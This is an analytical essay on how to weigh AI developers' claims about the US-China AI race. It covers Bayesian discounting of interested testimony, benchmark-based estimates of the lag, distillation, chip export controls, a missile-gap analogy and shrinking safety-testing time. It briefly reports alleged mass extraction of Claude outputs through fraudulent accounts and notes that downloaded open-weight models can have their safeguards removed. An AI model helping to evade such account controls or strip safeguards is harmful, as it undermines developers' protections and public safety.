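Suppose three developers each tell the senator that the rival is close. If their statements are independent, she can multiply the three ratios, 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, to get about 3.4, which raises her probability to 0.59. The statements are independent if, once the truth about the rival is known, knowing what one developer said doesn't help predict what the others will say.

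That condition fails when whatever leads one developer to make the claim falsely also leads the others to make it. A bill that threatens all three could do this, as could a rumour that all three believe. A shared motive doesn't break the condition by itself, because the 0.6 already includes the effect of each developer's motive. If the developers would always say the same thing, the second and third statements add nothing and the senator should stop at 0.39. If they follow a common line half the time and otherwise decide separately, she should end up at about 0.46.

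Dissent should change the senator's belief more than agreement does. If the three developers decide separately whether to make the claim, and two make it while the third passes up the chance, she should lower her probability to 0.19, which is below where she started. She needs to be sure, though, that the third developer had an occasion to speak.

One developer's claim can also reach her through a newspaper, a think tank and a colleague's speech, but all three still come from one source. If her original 0.30 came partly from articles that quoted the developer, she has already counted its claim.

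Agreement on an unlikely detail is much more convincing than agreement on a popular theme. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss what they call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses can make an implausible report more believable than a plausible one. Suppose three informants each have a 30 percent chance of knowing which foreign lab is closest, and otherwise pick a name at random. If there are only two candidates and all three informants name the same one, the probability that they are right is 0.86. With twenty candidates it is 0.98, because three people who were guessing would hardly ever choose the same name. This reasoning fails if the informants have a reason to prefer a particular name. For example, developers who want subsidies might all name the lab that most worries US officials.

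### How a claim changes trust in the speaker

So far the senator has treated the developer's reliability as fixed. But people also judge speakers by what they say, and philosophers have built models in which one report changes both the listener's belief in the claim and their belief about the speaker's reliability. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two best known.

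In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which makes the claim with probability a whether or not it is true. The listener doesn't know which kind she is facing, and gives probability r to the reliable kind. The two probabilities she needs are then:

probability of the claim if true = r + (1 − r)a

probability of the claim if false = (1 − r)a

The senator's 0.9 and 0.6 fit this model if r is 0.30 and a is about 0.86. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the developer is simply reporting the truth. If it isn't, she thinks there is about an 86 percent chance that it will call the rival close whatever the facts are.

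If h is her initial belief in the claim, then her trust in the developer after hearing it is

new r = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

which comes to 0.09/0.69, or about 0.13. So the developer's claim makes her somewhat more inclined to believe that the rival is close and much less inclined to trust the developer. If it had passed up the chance to make the claim, and she took this as its way of reporting that the rival wasn't close, her trust would have risen to about 0.68. In this model a claim raises trust only if the listener already thought it more probable than a. A developer that is forever warning about close rivals therefore gets little credit for one more warning, even from people who agree with it.

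People seem to judge a speaker's reliability partly by whether they expected the claim. In Collins, Hahn and colleagues' *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), volunteers rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading its claim. An expected claim raised the rating by about half a point. An unexpected one lowered it by 1.1 points in the first experiment, though the repeat was inconclusive.

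Listeners risk judging speakers by their own prejudices. A senator who doubts that the rival is close will lower her trust in every developer that says it is, including one that is right, and will then give that developer's next warning less weight. If she updates this way after each statement, her final view will also depend on the order in which she heard them.

Merdes and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy by simulating listeners who each received ten reports from one source. Listeners who kept revising their trust in the source were hardly more accurate than those who kept it fixed at about two-thirds. The other model they tested, Erik Olsson's, allows for a source that systematically says the opposite of the truth. But listeners who began with mild trust and no background knowledge could not detect such a source, because its reports were consistent with one another. Merdes and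 colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem for a listener who has no record of the source's past success.

### Where the two probabilities come from

The best estimates come from checking past statements against what later turned out to be true. Suppose the developer had 30 earlier occasions to comment on a rival. The rival was close on 10 of them, and the developer said so 9 times. The rival wasn't close on the other 20, but the developer made the same claim 12 times. The estimated probability that the developer says a rival is close is therefore 0.9 when it's true and 0.6 when it's false.

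Of the 21 statements the developer made, 9, or 43 percent, were true. That figure depends on how often rivals were close in those years as well as on the developer's candour, so it won't carry over to a period when rivals are closer. The scorer also has to include the occasions when the developer could have made the claim and didn't, which newspapers rarely report.

Few AI developers have made 30 checkable statements about rivals. If a developer had only two chances to make a false claim and took neither, its raw rate of false claims would be zero, and its next claim would count as proof. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary case in which the developer made a false claim and one in which it didn't, raising the rate to one in four. The correction is crude, but it prevents absurd conclusions from small samples.

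Research on other companies can help when the developer's own record is short. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2002; revised version published 2005), Rogers and Stocken compared 955 profit forecasts by 600 American companies with the profits those companies later reported. They also used signs such as disagreement among stock analysts to estimate how hard each company's profits were to predict. When profits are hard to predict, outsiders can't easily tell a slanted forecast from an honest mistake.

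Companies slanted their forecasts more when the slant was harder to detect. Under those conditions, financially distressed companies issued more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, presumably because their managers wanted to keep their jobs. Companies in concentrated industries, where the five largest had a big share of sales, issued more pessimistic forecasts than companies elsewhere. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they wanted to scare off potential competitors. Such companies tend to have higher profits, so they have more to lose when a new competitor arrives.

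Frontier AI has few leading developers and its profits are very hard to predict, so gloomy statements from those developers deserve some suspicion too. The senator treated an admission to investors as a statement against interest because she was thinking only about the share price. But talk of strong rivals and low profits may also discourage a start-up or its potential funders. If that raised the probability of a false admission from 0.03 to 0.10, her belief would rise to 0.56 instead of 0.81. Changing the 0.6 in the original example to 0.5 or 0.7 matters far less, and would leave her belief between 0.36 and 0.44. When a statement looks like strong evidence, it is worth putting most of the effort into estimating how often someone would make it falsely.

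Investors in Rogers and Stocken's sample discounted good-news forecasts according to how slanted they were likely to be, but took bad-news forecasts at face value. Yet both kinds were too optimistic by about the same amount on average. Share prices corrected for the slant in the bad news over roughly the next six weeks.

A company's previous forecast error did not significantly predict its next one, even among companies with an earlier forecast on record. This weakens the case for relying on track records, and suggests paying at least as much attention to what the company wants now and how easily outsiders could detect a misleading forecast. Rogers and Stocken also left out the incentives of companies that were raising money, because earlier research had found such companies' forecasts unbiased when the threat of lawsuits was severe. A developer's forecasts while it is selling shares may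 therefore be less biased than its motive suggests. These findings concern companies' forecasts of their own profits, though, not their claims about rivals.

The developer's statements to other audiences provide a further check, because what people say publicly and privately can differ. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) gives indirect evidence of this among stock analysts. Nobody recorded the private conversations, but analysts publicly recommended shares while fund managers connected to them were selling. The managers were more likely to vote for such analysts in industry awards, apparently as thanks. Among the shares that analysts recommended, those the voting managers bought did better than those they sold.

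The senator can similarly compare what the developer tells her with what it tells investors. If it tells her that the rival is close but doesn't mention this to investors, she should multiply the likelihood ratios in the first and last rows of her table. If she treats the two decisions as independent, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 0.72, or about 1.1. Her belief rises only from 0.30 to 0.32, because the developer's silence to investors offsets nearly all the evidence from its statement to her.

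### How people get the discount wrong

Many people discount a claim too little even when they know the speaker's motive. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation by Cain, cites earlier research which found that by the end of the 1990s American stock analysts were issuing about 50 buy recommendations for every sell recommendation. Eleven of the sixteen analysts who followed the energy company Enron still rated it a "buy" or "strong buy" less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy. A "buy" from an analyst who nearly always says "buy" has a likelihood ratio close to 1, while a lukewarm "hold" is almost a statement against interest.

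Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, found from New York Stock Exchange trading records that professional investors discounted analysts' recommendations, while small investors took them literally. Large traders did not react unusually to a "buy" and sold after a "hold", whereas small traders bought after a "buy" and did nothing after a "hold". Large traders were also more sceptical of a recommendation when the analyst had ties to the bank that had sold the company's shares, but small traders ignored those ties. Malmendier and Shanthikumar calculate that small investors lost money by trading this way.

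Telling people about a conflict of interest may not help them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed the value of coins in jars, which held $18.16 on average. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely and sent the students suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the student's guess was accurate, others if it was too high.

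| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess | Average size of the guesser's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess, and the guesser knew it | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high guess, and the guesser didn't know | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high guess, and the guesser knew it | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the guesser knew about their incentive. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers were making up for the discount they expected, and perhaps felt free to exaggerate because the guesser had been warned. The warned guessers received advice that was nearly $8 higher than the advice given to guessers with honest advisers, but they took only about $4 more off it.

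The average guess in the last row is almost exactly right, but only by luck, because even honest advisers undervalued the coins. The individual guesses were less accurate. A second experiment, described in Cain's dissertation, used house prices, which people judged better, and the advisers behaved the same way. On average, they suggested about $205,000 when they earned more for accuracy and the person they advised knew it, $236,000 when they had a hidden incentive to aim high, and $255,000 when they had to disclose that incentive.

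A number influences listeners even when they have good reason to ignore it. In another of Cain's studies, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted towards the figure, and the warnings made no significant difference. Forecasters would do well to write down their own estimate before reading a claim that a rival is "three months behind". Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that putting biased advice directly beside unbiased advice is another remedy.

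Some other experiments have found that disclosure helps, particularly with feedback or penalties for bad advice. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) respond that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. It is seldom that obvious whether AI developers are lying, and many of their staff presumably believe what they say about the race.

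Listeners can also discount too much. *Management forecast credibility and underreaction to news* (Ng, Tuna and Verdi, 2014) found that investors react too little to the news in managers' forecasts. A worse mistake is to treat an interested party's claim as evidence for its opposite. An unreliable speaker's claim may be worth nothing as evidence, but then it should leave the listener's belief unchanged. In the study by Collins and colleagues, people rated how convincing they found various claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and then learned who was making them. When the speaker was someone like a specialist nurse, the average rating rose by 1.8 points out of 10. When it was someone like a drug addict, the rating fell by 0.7, and in a repeat with different volunteers it fell by 1.7.

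A claim is evidence for its opposite only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false. For example, a developer with an obvious close rival may see no need to mention it, while one with an enormous lead may often bring up its rivals because it is fighting a monopoly suit. If the probability of the developer claiming to have a close rival were 0.5 when the rival was close and 0.8 when it wasn't, the senator would be right to lower her probability that the rival is close from 0.30 to 0.21 on hearing the claim. But she would also have to raise it to 0.52 if the developer said nothing. Anyone who reasons "they claim it, so it must be false" should also treat silence as evidence that it is true.

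## Checking claims about how close rivals are

A developer's claim that a foreign rival is "N months behind" is one of the few claims about competition that the senator can check directly, without relying only on what developers choose to say. Once a company has released a model, outsiders can test it and compare it with older ones.

Readers can check a claim about how close a rival is by using a measure of capability that the speaker neither runs nor picked. The gap is the number of months between the date the leader first reached a given score and the date the rival reached it. Readers can then calculate how much the gap would change if the scores were slightly wrong or if they compared the companies at a different score. Companies usually skip this last step, which can change the answer by months.

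### A worked example

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. The next table applies the procedure to the months around March 2025, when Lehane told the White House that America's lead was "not wide" and narrowing. Qwen3 Thinking comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

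| Score | First US model to reach it | First Chinese model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139.3 | o1, 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 1.1 months |
| 142.7 | o1, 17 December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 7.2 months |
| 145.3 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 3.3 months |
| 146.8 | o3, 16 April 2025 | None by 1 December 2025 | More than 7.5 months |

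Every row follows the procedure correctly, but the answers range from one month to more than seven. Companies release models every few months, and each release can raise a country's best score by several points, so the lag looks short just after a Chinese release and long just before one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this: compare the follower with the next frontier model above it, compare it with the next one below it, or, as scaling01 prefers, fit smooth trend lines to both countries' scores and measure the distance between them.

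Another option is to average the lag over every score in a range. Between 139.3 and 145.3, that gives about 4.9 months, but this is too low because it leaves out scores no Chinese model had reached yet.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Qwen3 Thinking 145.3, with a plausible range of 141.9 to 148.4. At the bottom of that range, the first US model to match it was o1, 7.2 months earlier. At the top, it would have beaten o3 and xAI's Grok 4, with little or no lag. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so as a rule of thumb, a one-point error shifts the lag by nearly four weeks. Qwen3 Thinking's lag is best reported as about three months, but possibly anything from zero to seven.

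OpenAI was right that the lead wasn't wide. DeepSeek-R1 matched a score that o1 had reached only five weeks earlier, and even counting from o1-mini, the best US model it had beaten, it was just over four months behind. Epoch found that Chinese models since 2023 have lagged US ones by seven months on average and 14 at most, so "narrowing" was fair too. But o3 came out a month after the letter, and no Chinese model in Epoch's data had caught up with it by December, so anyone who projected the narrowing forward would have been wrong about the rest of 2025. OpenAI didn't choose the timing of its letter, because the White House set the deadline for proposals.

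### Who runs the tests, and who pays

Besides Epoch, the main independent testers are Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on its Intelligence Index, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Analysts also estimate how many chips and how much computing power each side has.

| Source | Who pays | How it can mislead |
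|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mostly philanthropists, including Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic; OpenAI paid for one of its mathematics tests | New models have few results, so their scores have wide margins |
| Artificial Analysis | Businesses and AI developers that buy its data or private tests | A new mix of tests can reshuffle the ranking |
| CAISI | The US government | The government also wants it to promote American AI |
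| UK AISI | The British government | Its published lag covers only hacking |
| Chip and computing data | Research groups, governments and the chip sellers themselves | They measure what goes into a model, and many figures are guesses |

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". That interest could bias its estimates of the American lead in either direction, because a wide lead makes American companies look good and a narrow one makes CAISI's own work look urgent.

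CAISI's methods offer some protection against skewed results. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it committed to a set of benchmarks instead of picking them by their results, and DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on two of them. CAISI found that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, compared with about two months by DeepSeek's own figures.

DeepSeek's numbers were real, and CAISI reproduced one of them, but the two organizations used different tests. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 96 or 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent, so there was little difference between the models on these tests. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On hacking problems, they scored 32 and 71 percent.

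Percentage gaps are misleading for the same reason. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, under a headline about near parity. Two weeks later, CAISI published its estimate of an eight-month gap. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4's. All three figures could be accurate, because a percentage gap depends heavily on how many of the tests have become easy.

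Other Chinese developers have also rated themselves higher than outside testers did. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished programming test. Moonshot said that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 got through 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. (That was a test of hacking only, so it doesn't refute Moonshot's broader claim.)

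Chinese developers that want customers and American developers that want help from Washington both have reason to exaggerate how close Chinese models are to American ones. An American company that quotes a Chinese company's own scores is therefore citing a source with the same bias on this question, even though the two are rivals.

Small choices in the set-up matter as well. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* admits that its tests probably underrate such models slightly, because its staff didn't tune the set-up to them. (Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run. The leading ones are mostly Chinese.)

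None of these sources cover most unreleased models. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, a Chinese model that matches it in June is two months behind by release date but perhaps five months behind in fact. The Chinese company may also have been holding back a model, so release dates can either understate or overstate the gap.

### The latest gap

| Published | Comparison | Gap |
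|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI: GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI: GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| 2026 | Epoch AI: open-weight against closed models since January | 4 months |

In mid-2026, the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best American models on the market. The gap in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months that UK AISI measured for most of 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but it took that figure from outside data, so it isn't a separate measurement.

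A lag can shrink in months while staying the same in index points. Epoch AI reports that the four-month lag of 2026 corresponds to 8 points on its index. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, the leaders would have needed nearly seven months to gain 8 points, but they now improve faster. The lag in months is the more useful measure for someone preparing defences against the next generation of hacking tools. For comparing what the two countries' models can do today, the difference in points is more useful.

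By December the gap had changed again. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. Artificial Analysis had revised its index in late October, adding harder tasks and more unpublished tests. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version. 祁 thinks the new tests exposed a gap that the old ones had hidden, which is close to a statement against interest because 祁 runs an AI business in China.

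The same week, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave a more flattering figure, reporting that the model had matched an American one within 93 days. But that American model may not have been the best one. There is no good way to convert the 18 points into months until someone establishes when an American model first scored 47 on the new index.

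### Learning from a rival's answers

Some of China's progress may come from distilling American models, which means training a new model on their outputs. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, extracted more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) repeats this figure and also notes that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. That is weaker evidence, because the web is full of ChatGPT's writing and V3 could have picked up the habit there.

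Anthropic has an interest in this accusation because it wants protection from low-cost imitators, and only Anthropic can see its own accounts. But a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on American models.

Distillation makes a lag harder to interpret in two ways. A distilled model may do well on familiar tasks and badly on others, so the measured lag depends even more on which tests are used. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain K3's weak results on the hardest hacking tasks. The lag also depends on what the leader does. If Chinese companies learn from each American release, a faster American company may give them better material sooner, and a rival that is always four months behind might fall much further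 back if it lost access. A developer that cites such a rival as its reason to hurry leaves out that its own releases may be helping the rival keep up.

### Chips and export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chip companies and AI developers have made opposite claims about the policy to the U.S. government.

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. In May 2025 he called the export controls "a failure", saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent and that the controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter over chips it could no longer sell in China. In November Huang told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, then said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind".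 The next day the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI's o3 had passed that model's score on Epoch's index 204 days earlier.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success made export controls on chips more important. He wrote that its V3 model roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older. He used V3 for this comparison even though DeepSeek had already released R1, which was much closer to the frontier. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors can't buy chips, and perhaps also if more chips are left for American buyers. That spring, Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters, and Nvidia accused it of telling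 "tall tales".

This conflict is useful to a regulator because the two companies are biased in opposite directions. Nvidia would have little reason to lobby so hard unless Chinese companies wanted many more of its chips than they could get. Its lobbying therefore supports Amodei's premise that a lack of chips is holding China back, but it doesn't settle whether the controls also speed up China's own chip industry, as Huang says.

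Data on computing power are a poor guide to how close American and Chinese developers are now. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 100 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3 Thinking, yet Grok 4 scored only about two points higher. GPT-5 scored higher than either, with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's computation. Epoch labels its estimates for both American models speculative. Such data may be more useful for forecasting, because a country with more chips can run more experiments and serve more customers.

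### Is China racing?

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI claimed a narrow lead and warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). It also said that if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American ones couldn't use copyrighted works, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google said in its own submission that month that "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

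Measuring China's lag in AI can show whether it is close behind the United States, but not whether its leaders are trying to reach some decisive form of AI first, or whether lighter American rules would stop them.

Abiri accepts that China is close and draws the opposite conclusion. The gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, he writes, so any lead that America bought by dropping safety rules would soon disappear, while the danger would remain. In his view the race story survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. (He teaches at Peking University, which a suspicious reader might hold against him, but his figures come from Stanford.)

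Arbel and Tokson argue that there is no race in the usual sense, because there is no finish line. OpenAI showed with o1 in September 2024 that a new kind of reasoning model worked, and DeepSeek had its own four months later. Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race can start one, and that it gives developers "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University similarly argued that the supposed race for decisive superiority owes more to American rhetoric than to anything Beijing is known to be doing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The clearest official call for such a race that they quote came in 2024 from a commission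 set up by the US Congress. It recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

One reply is that China's intentions matter less than what its models can do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay the release of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The House committees wrote in November that nobody could still assume that Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in areas such as hacking. Their main example was a Z.ai model that could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. Five months is only slightly less than six, and the comparison came from an unnamed American developer. But the committees were right to worry, because anyone can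 download the Z.ai model and remove its safeguards.

The committees also found that the Chinese government was supporting its developers with state money and wanted an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". These findings are good evidence of a contest for customers and influence, but much weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence.

Another reply is that if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a country that is a few months ahead might never be caught. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself called such a change plausible, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. They also quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". So far the evidence is against this prediction. GLM-5.2 took about six months to match GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. But 祁 suspects that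 self-improvement is one reason the Americans have recently pulled away, and if so, the prediction may still come true. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow any rapid self-improvement. Whether a short lead could become permanent matters more to the case for racing than whether the lag is four months or eight, but no current test can settle it.

### The missile gap

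Americans had a similar argument in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets might have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. In 1959 Senator Stuart Symington, a former head of the Air Force, said the Soviets would have 3,000 within three years.

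By August 1960 the agencies no longer agreed on a number, and their estimates for mid-1961 closely matched their interests.

| Who | Soviet long-range missiles expected by mid-1961 | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | It wanted more bombers and missiles |
| CIA | 150 | It bought no missiles |
| Army and Navy | 50 | They competed with the Air Force for money |

Others gained from the higher estimates too. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. One of Symington's main informants was an executive at Convair, which built America's Atlas missile. Khrushchev benefited because the Americans' fear made him look stronger than he was. He and the US Air Force were enemies, but both had an interest in a high estimate of Soviet missiles. Similarly, a Chinese AI developer that claims parity and an American one that warns of it both have an interest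 in people believing that the Chinese developer has caught up.

President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy planes. But he couldn't reveal the photographs, and the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960. By September 1961, after more satellite flights, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50. The true number was apparently about four, while the United States had several dozen.

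The CIA had no missiles to sell, but its estimate was still inaccurate because it, too, was guessing from what Soviet factories could produce. Only the photographs showed what the factories had actually made. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Satellites can find a data center, but they can't show how good the models inside it are, so testers have to wait for a release.

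The photographs also came too late to stop the build-up. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

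## Checking claims that the race forces a developer's hand

The United States kept building missiles after its defence secretary admitted that there was no missile gap, so the gap can't have been the only reason for building them. When AI developers say that competition forces their hand, it may likewise not be their only reason. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. They described OpenAI's own pause in training that year as a competitive disadvantage, and proposed limits that developers would share. A reader could accept every measurement of how close OpenAI's rivals are and still wonder whether competition is the reason OpenAI continues its work.

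### Three claims in one

"We can't slow down because others won't" contains three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would carry on if the speaker slowed | What rivals did after earlier delays | They may have had other reasons for what they did |
| The speaker would lose by slowing | Customers, revenue and staff lost during a delay | The speaker holds the figures, and a short delay says little about a long one |
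| The speaker would slow if rivals did | Support for rules that bind everyone; conduct when well ahead | The rivals have never all slowed down |

Rivals' conduct is visible. For example, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026, which is weak evidence against the claim that Chinese companies never wait. The losses from slowing down are harder to see, and they may be smaller than developers think. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer, however often participants say they are racing.

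The hardest claim to test is that a developer would slow down if its rivals did. The table shows, in invented units, how much a developer that races reluctantly and one that races eagerly would each value the possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Reluctant racer | Eager racer |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

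A reluctant developer would stop racing if its rival did, while an eager one would keep going. If the rival races, both kinds race too, and both can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave them worse off. They would behave differently only if the rival held back, which outsiders have not seen. Two reluctant developers are in a stag hunt, and two eager ones are in a prisoner's dilemma, though commentators often say "prisoner's dilemma" and then describe a stag hunt. To stop reluctant developers, a regulator may need only to give them a reliable way to see that the others have stopped, but eager ones need penalties.

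The race to build the atomic bomb is a rare case in which the rival dropped out. Fear of a German bomb drove the early Manhattan Project, but by the end of 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany's defeat looked certain. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that there was no German bomb to beat, but nearly everyone else stayed. America was still at war with Japan, which gave them another reason to continue, and an AI developer whose rivals stopped would probably find other reasons too.

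### What outsiders can watch

Release dates are the easiest thing to check. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later. An OpenAI executive said the code red wasn't the reason for the date, however.

Coincidences like these are weaker evidence than they may seem. If a company's rivals together make 50 notable releases a year on random dates, about 62 percent of all days fall within three days of one. It is stronger evidence if the company brings a release forward after a rival's announcement, especially if it drops a planned safety test to meet the new date. If it doesn't drop a test, it may only be competing for headlines.

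The time a company allows for safety testing is more relevant. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that month that some testers got less than a week to test o3, and the Washington Post had reported something similar about GPT-4o the year before.

| Model | Released | Reported time for safety testing | Competition at the time |
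|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | No rival had released a comparable model |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for tests of catastrophic risks | Google's conference was the next day |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks earlier |

Testing time fell as rivals drew closer, as it would under race pressure. But OpenAI had also automated many of its tests, which would save time even for a company with no competitors. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, told the Financial Times that OpenAI had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Whether the shorter process would find the same problems matters more, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

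Spending can show whether a company gives up anything for safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the computing power. The report suggests that OpenAI broke its promise, but it doesn't show that rivals were to blame, since the company may have preferred to use the computing power for products. A safety budget that shrinks when a rival catches up and recovers when the rival falls behind would be better evidence of competitive pressure. Hiring is a cruder guide because, although anyone can count job adverts and resignations, the company decides which jobs to call safety work.

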